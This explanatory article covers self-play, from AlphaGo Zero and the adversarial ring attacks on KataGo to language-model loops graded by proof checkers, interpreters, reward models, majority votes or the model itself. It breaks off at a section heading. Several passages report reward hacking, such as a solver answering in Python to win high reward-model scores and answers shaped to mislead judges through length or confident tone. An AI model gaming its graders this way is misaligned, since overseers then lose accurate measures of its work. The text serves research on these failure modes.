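# Language-model self-play without an external check, and degradation across generations

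## How self-play works when the rules decide who wins

Self-play is a training method in which a program's opponents, tasks or comparison answers come from the program itself or its earlier versions. Researchers developed it for board games. The program plays both sides, the rules determine who won, and the program learns from the result. In Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human player, in some cases without using any human games.

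Developers now train language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a similar loop. The model writes a problem, answers it, and receives a score. In a board game, the score comes from an external check, a source of correctness outside the player. Some language-model loops also have an external check, such as an interpreter that runs the model's code. In others, the model grades its own work, with no external check on the grade.

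When language-model self-play without an external check goes wrong, the cause is often hard to identify. The model may be rewarded for errors because nothing external checks its output. The recursion may also do harm, since each generation learns from text that the previous one wrote. Some damage also comes from further training itself, which affects any finished model, whoever wrote the data. Board games help separate these causes because they combine a great deal of recursion with a perfect check, the rules that decide who wins.

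### One training cycle of AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Players capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game from the rules alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its training round by round.

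The program has two parts, a neural network and a search. The network takes a position *s* and returns a probability for every move (*p*) and a number (*v*) that estimates whether the player to move will win. At the start, the network's weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

The program first plays games against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows a line of moves, choosing at every step the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move. *U* is a bonus that is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search adds that evaluation to the averages along the path. Good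 moves collect more visits than bad ones, and the visit counts, turned into probabilities *π*, determine the move that the program plays. For the first 30 moves, it draws at random in proportion to the counts, and throughout the game it adds noise to the network's move probabilities, so that the games differ.

A game ends when both sides pass or when it reaches 722 moves. The program then applies the scoring rule to the final board and assigns *z* = +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. It stores every position of the game as a triple (*s*, *π*, *z*).

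The network now learns from these triples by reducing the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term pulls the estimate *v* toward the actual result, the second pulls the move probabilities *p* toward those the search produced, and the third keeps the weights *θ* small. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces that network and generates the next 25,000 games. Because it guides the search better, these games are better to learn from.

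After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a related program that had first been trained on human games. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero but played worse.

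The successor, AlphaZero, extended the method to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, added a score of 0 for draws and dropped the 55% test. Instead, one network updates continually and always plays the latest version of itself. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish, a champion chess program, and eight to Elmo, a champion shogi program.

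In self-play, the rules determine the starting position, the legal moves, the position that follows each move, when the game ends and who wins. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before it chooses a move. Training changes only the network's weights, so it cannot make a lost game count as a win.

In AlphaGo Zero, the rules decide who wins, with one small exception. To save computing time, the program resigns when it estimates that a game is lost, so that estimate decides the result instead of the rules. To check these estimates, the designers turned resignation off in 10% of games and played them to the end. They set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations came in games the program could have won.

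However, only *z* comes from outside the program, which produces the other training target, *π*, itself. Training on *π* still improves the network because the search looks ahead, which usually yields much stronger moves than the raw network does, and because real results keep correcting the estimates on which the search relies. The three-day run had nearly two hundred rounds of 25,000 games each, and training used only the latest 500,000 games, so old data kept dropping out. Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress and no catastrophic forgetting, so a program can evidently learn from its own games for this many rounds without degrading. Generative models that learn from their own output can lose rare content over the generations (model collapse). A Go program has an easier task because it can abandon weak moves permanently, and the loss of variety doesn't matter.

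### Why zero-sum games suit self-play

In one class of games, there is a good argument that practicing against oneself prepares a player for other opponents.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy "will not lose on expectation against any opponent", according to *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a learning algorithm for board and card games. If even the opponent's best reply gains nothing, no other reply can. A player with such a strategy doesn't need to know how humans play, so it matters little that it trained only against a copy of itself.

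The distance from this ideal has a name, exploitability: how much a strategy loses on average against the reply that punishes it most, compared with equilibrium play. For strategies *π*₁ and *π*₂ with payoffs *u*₁ and *u*₂, it is

½ [ max *u*₁(*π*₁′, *π*₂) + max *u*₂(*π*₁, *π*₂′) ],

where each maximum runs over all the strategies to which that player could switch. At equilibrium it is zero.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee weakens. For example, when two drivers must each pick a side of the road, both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria. A driver who learned to keep left among copies of itself will crash in a town where everyone keeps right. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so either player can use their strategy from any equilibrium and keep the guarantee.

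An unbeatable strategy is worth having, but self-play does not always find one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the standard result that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, where both players see everything. In other games, such as poker, it can cycle through strategies instead of converging. The proofs apply to idealized procedures, so they don't guarantee convergence for a neural network trained on a few million games of Go, which has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

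Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example of this cycling. Suppose version 1 of a player always picks rock. Version 2 trains to beat it and always picks paper. Version 3 picks scissors, version 4 picks rock again, and so on. Every version beats its predecessor, so the training log shows an unbroken series of wins, but version 100 is exactly as exploitable as version 1. The loop never reaches the equilibrium strategy, which is to pick each option with equal probability.

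In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play assumes a player who beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption is safe when strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. When strength isn't transitive, a player can keep beating the latest version without improving overall. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) demonstrates that training against the latest version oscillates even in Matching Pennies, a game with two choices per player. One remedy is to train against a whole population of opponents, including past versions.

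### The attacks on KataGo

Go looked safe from this because both players see the whole board, so an unbeatable strategy exists that needs no randomness. Some theorists had also argued that real games become more transitive as players improve. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether Go was safe using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play as AlphaZero does.

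Researchers trained an attacker that played all its games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network but couldn't see or change the weights, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which gave the attacker the win under the scoring rule. The researchers patched KataGo against this and trained another attacker.

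The second attacker found a deeper weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones, which now form a ring. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but takes none of them. For most of the game, often until one move before the capture, it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%.

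The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of search, and KataGo is already well beyond human strength at this setting. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, a circular ranking that was unexpected at this level of play.

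People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in ordinary play by two games to one in July 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But Shin received a two-stone head start and had five hours of thinking time against KataGo's 20 seconds a move, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported during the match.

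KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker eventually won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) systematically tested three defences. They attacked later KataGo networks that had received more of the special training. They ran nine rounds of an arms race in which attacker and defender took turns learning. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case KataGo's convolutional design, which processes the board in local patches, caused the weakness. Newly trained attackers defeated all three defences.

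| Program under attack | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | some games start from ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | the same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
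| KataGo, May 2024 | the same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after the arms race | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences helped somewhat. Attacks took more compute and mostly became less reliable, and protecting against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the defended programs did not generalize, and they lost again to a ring of a slightly different shape, which a human novice would handle in the same way as the old one. These figures stop at May 2024, and KataGo's public training run has since moved to transformer models. The one recent sign is a livestream remark by Ke Jie, a former world number one, that deliberately senseless play still beats the best programs, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). I would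 not read much into it, because it comes with no win rate.

One possible explanation for this weakness, despite a perfect referee, is that the referee labels only the games that take place. Each *z* correctly records who won between two copies of the same player, and the 99% confidence may well have been justified against another copy of KataGo. But if neither copy builds rings, the training data has no labels for positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues lean toward this explanation, suggesting that an opponent of identical strength and habits discourages exploration. They have ruled out the convolutional design as the sole cause, though a general weakness of deep learning remains possible. The arms race is evidence against missing examples being the whole explanation, since that defender saw thousands of rings and still misjudged new ones.

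### What changes with language

When a language model summarizes a contract, any string of text is a legal move, many different summaries are acceptable, and there is no final position that a rule could score. The summary has to be judged some other way, and in a self-play loop the judge may be the model that wrote it. An update to the model's weights can then make a bad summary win by changing the judge. AlphaGo Zero was protected from this because the rules of Go decided who won, and updates to its weights could not change those rules.

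The zero-sum argument also no longer applies when a judge picks the winner. A contest between the new model's summary and the old model's can be zero-sum, but its equilibrium is the summary the judge prefers to any other, so the quality of that summary depends on how well the judge evaluates summaries.

Some language tasks have an external check. Arithmetic problems can come with known answers, tests can check code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. The rules of Go, however, define the task as well as the winner, because every game starts from the same empty board. A language model that invents its own problems may produce ones that are trivial, ambiguous or impossible.

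### How training changes a language model

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling means drawing an answer from this distribution, token by token, so eight samples for one question may give eight different answers.

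Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which makes the model more likely to produce texts like those. Because all of a model's behaviours share the same weights, fine-tuning on mathematics can also change how it answers unrelated questions.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores, called rewards, instead of examples to copy. It samples answers, each answer is scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A reward is grounded if it comes from an external check and intrinsic if it comes from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or its own grading.

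A common form of the update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model samples a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward *r*ᵢ is compared with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The update then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage *A*ᵢ. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, as happens when a problem is far too easy or far too hard, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The calculation is the same whatever the source of the rewards, so if a grader mistakenly rewards wrong answers,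 the update reinforces them just as strongly.

Entropy is one of two quantities that track how such updates change the distribution. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability: *H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*), summed over possible outputs *y*. Four equally likely answers give 2 bits. If one of the four has a 97% probability and the others have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

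KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution *P* is from another, *Q*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) log [*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is zero when the distributions *P* and *Q* are the same. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the reward to keep the model in training, *P*, close to a reference copy from before training, *Q*. Its value depends on the order of *P* and *Q*. If the reference spreads its probability evenly over four answers and the model moves all of its probability onto one of them, *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is only 2 bits, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty. For the same change, *D*(*Q*‖*P*) would be infinite, because the model gives zero probability to answers that the reference still produces.

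Measuring performance also takes two numbers. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct, which for a question with success rate *q* equals 1 − (1 − *q*)*ᵏ*. A model that has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%. A second model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half scores 50% on both. Training that turned the first model into the second would look like a large gain when measured by pass@1 and a large loss when measured by pass@10.

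## Where language self-play gets its reward

In most recent language self-play systems, a proposer writes a question, a solver answers it, and a verifier turns the answer into the reward that trains both the proposer and the solver. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes this scheme. One model often plays several of these roles. The systems differ mainly in what they use as the verifier.

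The term "self-play" doesn't specify where the reward comes from. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a loop as self-improvement even if it uses outside verifiers, teacher models or reward models, as long as it runs without people correcting it along the way. The systems differ in how much of their reward comes from outside, from one that relies on a proof checker to one that computes its reward from the model's own probabilities.

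### A proof checker

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, trained a model to write programs in Rust and checked them with Verus, a tool that proves whether a program meets a formal specification. A specification states mathematically which inputs a program may receive and what must be true of its output. Ordinary tests try a few inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. A program that Verus accepts meets its specification on every permitted input.

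In each round, the solver, Alibaba's small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, writes ten programs for every specification in a pool, and Verus accepts or rejects each one. Wilf and colleagues then fine-tune the original model on the accepted programs, keeping at most one per specification. Each specification's pass rate also determines its difficulty: easy at 80% or more, medium from 20% to below 80%, hard above zero but below 20%, and impossible at zero. The proposer's weights stay fixed, but the twelve graded examples in its prompt change. It writes new specifications at a requested difficulty, which join the pool.

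Wilf and colleagues avoided GRPO because Verus sometimes rejects correct programs, though it never accepts wrong ones. GRPO would make the model less likely to write those correct programs, whereas fine-tuning on accepted programs leaves them out of the training data.

The pool started with 274 specifications derived from human-written problems. After training, the solver reached a pass@1 of 25.3% on MBPP-Verified, a separate set of 78 basic programming tasks, compared with 11.0% after repeated training on the starting problems alone.

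Wilf and colleagues also ran the loop without checking the solutions, training on every program the solver wrote. Pass@1 fell from 25.3% to 11.3% on MBPP-Verified and from 65.6% to 31.8% on the starting problems. This comparison isolates the effect of removing the check unusually well, because the loop was still recursive and still produced new problems. On MBPP-Verified, the drop was about as large as the earlier gain from the new problems. The unchecked loop did not ruin the model, but each round restarted from the original weights, so damage could carry over only through the data.

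Even Verus checks only whether a program meets its specification. If the specification requires only a sorted output, a program that discards its input and returns an empty list passes. The filter on new specifications tests whether they are well formed, so whether a task is worth solving still depends on the proposer.

### A program interpreter

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no human-written problems. One model proposes problems and solves them, Python checks the answers, and the only starting example is a program that returns its input unchanged.

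Each task consists of a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* that the program produces. The proposer writes *p* and *i*, and Python runs the program to obtain *o*. The model therefore doesn't need to know the answer to its own question. The solver then has to recover whichever part is missing:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives the right output counts.
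- In induction, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description and writes a program, which Python tests on pairs that the solver has not seen.

Python rejects proposals that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success *s* over several attempts. It is 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − *s*. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. For example, the proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, but only 0.5 if it succeeds in four. Badly formatted responses incur a penalty. Both roles update the same weights. Advantages are computed much as in GRPO, except that the mean and standard deviation come from all tasks of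 the same type and role.

This training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on code and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on code. The best comparison model trained on human-curated problems used 57,000 of them and averaged 48.6. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to over 13 at 14 billion.

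Any competent fine-tuning of a raw model would probably produce some of that gain. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7B model scores 46.7, compared with 39.8 for the raw version. The interpreter checks only answers, not the reasoning behind them, and Zhao and colleagues report that a version based on Meta's Llama model occasionally produced alarming reasoning.

*SAGE* describes another way to reward a proposer in code tasks. The proposer must predict the solution to its own problem, and it earns a positive reward only if its prediction is right and its opponent fails. This discourages problems that nobody can solve.

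Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the self-play literature in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found it concentrated in domains where a program can verify the answer.

### Human text and human preferences

An earlier approach used existing text as the standard. SPIN, introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), starts from a dataset of prompts with good answers. The previous version of the model answers the same prompts, and the new version learns to raise the probability of the dataset's answer relative to the previous version's. Only the new version's weights change, and it provides the answers for comparison in the next round.

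SPIN rewards an answer for looking more like the dataset than like the model's own output, without checking whether the answer is correct. The signal vanishes once the model's output is indistinguishable from the dataset, so the dataset limits how much the model can improve.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues generated by ChatGPT, so the "human" target was partly synthetic. After one round of SPIN, with 50,000 generated answers, the model roughly matched one trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 62,000 new examples. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. After the second round, SPIN outperformed DPO on most benchmarks.

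Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, removed the fixed prompts as well. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct plays both proposer and solver, with a special prompt for the proposer. For each query *q*, the solver writes several answers, and a separate reward model gives each one a score *R*. The average of these scores is *V*(*q*). An answer's advantage is *R* − *V*(*q*), and the proposer's is *V̄* − *V*(*q*), where *V̄* is the average over all queries in the batch. The proposer is therefore rewarded for queries on which the solver scores below the batch average. Both roles update the same weights.

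This competitive game sometimes broke down over time into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project, the solver learned to answer most queries in Python, even when the query didn't ask for code. The proposer had no incentive to correct this, because it was rewarded for finding queries that led to low scores, and these useless answers scored high.

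Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model scores each query and its answer out of seven, with one point for each criterion met, such as a clear instruction or an answer that covers the core of the question. Both players receive this score, so the proposer now gets a lower reward for writing gibberish, and the game is no longer zero-sum. One sample query, from iteration 1,000, requests a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank. They say that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", though the sample queries they print stop at 1,500 iterations.

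They tested the result on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instructions on which a judge model, here GPT-4o, compares two answers. When the original model is compared with itself, a third of the comparisons are ties, so it wins a third of the time. The win rate against it was 40.6% after self-play with the quality score, 40.1% after self-play without the score, and 40.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions. The half-point difference between the two self-play results is well within the noise on a benchmark of about 800 instructions. A second experiment gives better evidence for the quality score. It started from the model that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning, and the win rate rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it.

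"Data-free" refers to the prompts. The main reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on preference data that people helped curate. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of this model's scores limits what the loop can achieve. With the OpenAssistant reward model, the reward rose during training but AlpacaEval scores did not.

### The generation-verification gap

Without an outside scorer, a model needs some ability to tell its better answers from its worse ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this ability with a quantity they call the generation-verification gap:

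gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*g*)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *f* is the model that writes the answers, *g* is the model that scores them, and *J* is average accuracy. *f*[*w*(*g*)] stands for *f*'s answers after filtering or reweighting by *g*'s scores. When a model judges its own work, *f* and *g* are the same.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, 40 of them correct, and then grades them itself, approving 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 approved answers, 60% are correct. That is a gap of 20 points over the original 40%, so training on the approved answers can teach the model something. If the model had instead approved half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, however confidently, the approved set would still be 40% correct and the gap would be zero.

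The gap can be large when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Solving a sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and block. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that checking a sum takes nearly as much work as solving it. A model that checks a total by adding the two numbers again may well repeat its mistake. Trivia is harder still to check from memory, because a model that doesn't know a date has nothing to compare its answer with.

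Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question and having the model score each one. On trivia questions, Alibaba's Qwen-2 models had gaps below one percentage point at every size, although the largest answered 41% correctly. On four-by-four sudokus, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own scores raised that by 17 percentage points. Models of 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing. A check that takes little computation therefore helps only if the model can carry it out.

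The gap also depends on which model writes the answers. When Song and colleagues paired different models, the gap was larger with stronger verifiers and smaller with stronger writers, because a strong writer's errors are harder to spot. If the writer improves while the verifier stays the same, the verifier will gradually become less useful.

### Tests and votes from the model itself

Chen and colleagues chose their rewards based on this difference in effort. The only human input is a prompt that names a topic and describes the kind of problem wanted. One model both proposes and solves the problems, and reinforcement learning updates it in both roles, with proposer updates every five steps.

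For programming, where checking is easier, the proposer writes a problem and five unit tests, each an input with its expected output. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer gets a reward of 1 if the solver passes some but not all. An interpreter runs the program, as in Absolute Zero, but the proposer supplies the expected outputs instead of Python computing them. A wrong expected output will lower the solver's reward for a correct program, and the interpreter cannot detect the error. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct on 123 problems from the programming site Codeforces rose from 32.0% to 39.1%.

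For arithmetic and algebra, nobody supplies a reference answer. The solver answers each question four times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 unless the four answers all agree or all differ. This majority-vote reward measures agreement, so it is useful only as far as the answers that agree tend to be correct.

One printed example shows how the majority answer can differ from the correct one. At step 20 the proposer generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver divided 384 by 104, got about 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235, when the exact value is about 235.7. If most of the other attempts had also rounded down, 235 would have been rewarded. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that consistently converges on a wrong answer has no means of correction.

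They also ran a useful control, rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the required format, whatever the answer was. All figures are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that self-play produced genuine gains in reasoning. That is reasonable for multiplication, where formatting accounts for less than a quarter of the improvement. For algebra, formatting accounts for about 70% of the improvement, and the rest amounts to roughly five questions on a 100-question test. Each trained score is also the best reached at any point in 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, which makes the method look better than it is and would hide a later decline.

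When Chen and colleagues never updated the proposer, the solver still reached 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on algebra. Much of the benefit came from practising on self-made questions, and little came from the proposer adapting to the solver.

### The model as its own judge

Essays, advice and conversation usually have no single final answer to vote on. Self-Rewarding Language Models, introduced by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues in 2024, has the model grade its own writing instead. The model answers each prompt several times and scores the answers against written criteria. DPO then trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model writes and grades in the next round. Meta-Rewarding Language Models, a successor from the same year, also has the model compare its own gradings and train on the ones it rates higher. This can make the grading more consistent,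 but any error that affects both the grading and the comparison of gradings goes uncorrected.

Kuba and colleagues kept their judge frozen, so their solver could exploit the judge's weaknesses without changing them. In a self-rewarding loop, training changes the judge too. If training increases the model's bias toward long answers, the next round will reward length more.

Self-grading is also unreliable even before training begins. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. Yu and colleagues gave judge models 150 comparisons designed to mislead them with length, formatting or a confident tone. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer 54% of the time, barely above chance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so only 36% of the time. With an explicit list of criteria, both reached about 75%. These comparisons were deliberately difficult,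 but training pushes a model toward answers that mislead the judge in the same ways, because those answers earn high reward.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to avoid judges altogether. A proposer writes a query *q* and a hint *h*. A separate model, the generator, first answers without the hint, producing tokens *a*₁ to *a*_T. The proposer's reward is based on how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator sees the hint:

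*δ* = (1/*T*) Σ [log *P*(*a*ₜ | *q*, earlier tokens) − log *P*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *h*, earlier tokens)].

*δ* is near zero if the hint gives the generator no new information, and large if the hint changes what the generator would have written. GRPO trains the proposer to raise *δ*, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. The generator then answers each query with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer even without the hint. Huang and colleagues use only pairs from the lower half of the *δ* range for this step, partly because a high *δ* may mean that the hint revealed the answer.

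The weak point is that *δ* measures any change, including change for the worse. Suppose the generator correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the hint states that the capital is the country's largest city. The hint makes "Canberra" less likely, so *δ* rises, and if the pair survives the filter, DPO teaches the model to prefer "Sydney". Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee for an idealized version of the method, but the proof assumes that the hinted answers are usually better, which an external check would normally establish.

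The measured gains are small. After two rounds, the average over seven scores rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores come from a single instruction-following benchmark. The largest improvement was on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, where Qwen rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, while its conversation score fell slightly. R-Zero, a self-play system that uses majority votes, did better on both AIME tests with Qwen, but its average ended below the starting model's. Removing the *δ* filter lowered Qwen's first-round average from 34.96 to 34.65, so most of that round's gain did not depend on the filter.

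### The "no new information" objection

There is a simple argument that none of these closed loops should work. If a model writes the questions, the answers and the grades, everything it trains on was already in its weights, apart from random noise. Information theory makes this precise. Let *W* be the facts about the world, *θ*₀ the weights before self-play and *θ*₁ the weights after it. If *θ*₁ depends only on *θ*₀ and random draws, the data-processing inequality gives

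*I*(*W*; *θ*₁) ≤ *I*(*W*; *θ*₀),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The loop cannot learn a fact about the world that the original weights did not contain.

The inequality is correct, but it counts what the weights determine and ignores how much work it takes to get an answer out of them. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, and AlphaZero still had to play millions of games to find good ones. A language model can likewise hold knowledge that it uses unreliably. The large Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of its sudokus, but about 26% of the answers it approved were correct. Training on those answers can move the extra computation, many attempts followed by a check, into the model's first attempt. Song and colleagues express the possible gain as

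*J*(*f*ₜ₊₁) − *J*(*f*ₜ) ≥ gap(*f*ₜ) − *ε*,

where *f*ₜ is the model in round *t* and *ε* is the accuracy lost when the new model imitates the filtered answers imperfectly. A positive gap larger than *ε* therefore guarantees improvement in that round, with no new facts required.

Improvement isn't guaranteed to last. When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. They note that earlier self-rewarding work had reached a similar plateau. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@*k* rose for small *k* but fell for large *k*, so the model became more reliable but found correct answers to fewer questions when given many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that it fails to recognize rare correct answers and settles on common wrong ones. Some of the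 first-round gain in the smaller models came from better formatting, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

The inequality does not apply to an outside check, because the check's verdicts do not come from *θ*₀. But the check adds information only about what it can test. A Python interpreter, for example, can check what a program returns but not who signed a treaty. The table lists the systems by source of correctness and shows whether training can alter that source.

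| System | Who writes the tasks | Source of correctness | Can training alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose, Solve, Verify | Model, from human-derived examples | Proof checker | No |
| Absolute Zero | Model | Python computes the answers | No |
| SPIN | Existing dataset | Similarity to the dataset's answers | No |
| Language Self-Play | Model | Outside reward model, plus a frozen copy of the model | No |
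| Self-Questioning, code | Model | Python runs tests that the model wrote | Yes, through the tests |
| Self-Questioning, mathematics | Model | Majority vote | Yes |
| Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding | Mostly the model | The model's own grades | Yes |
| G-Zero | Separate proposer model | Shift in the generator's own probabilities | Yes, between rounds |

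## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A majority-vote reward needs no reference answers, so developers can apply it to any set of questions, including test questions. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), introduced by Zuo and colleagues in 2025, developers use this reward to train a model on unlabelled test questions, then measure its accuracy on the same questions. Because the questions already exist, the model's failures cannot be due to badly made tasks of its own.

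Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. The model is then updated on 32 of the solutions, which are rewarded for matching the label. The next step takes its labels from the updated model's answers, so the label for a question can change as the model changes.

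Liao and colleagues report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% and Qwen3-4B from 50.4% to 88.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Better mathematics probably doesn't account for all of this improvement. Before training, the smaller model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 32.5% of the second-hardest group. Badly formatted or unfinished answers would explain this pattern better than a lack of mathematical skill alone.

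### Two rounds of arithmetic

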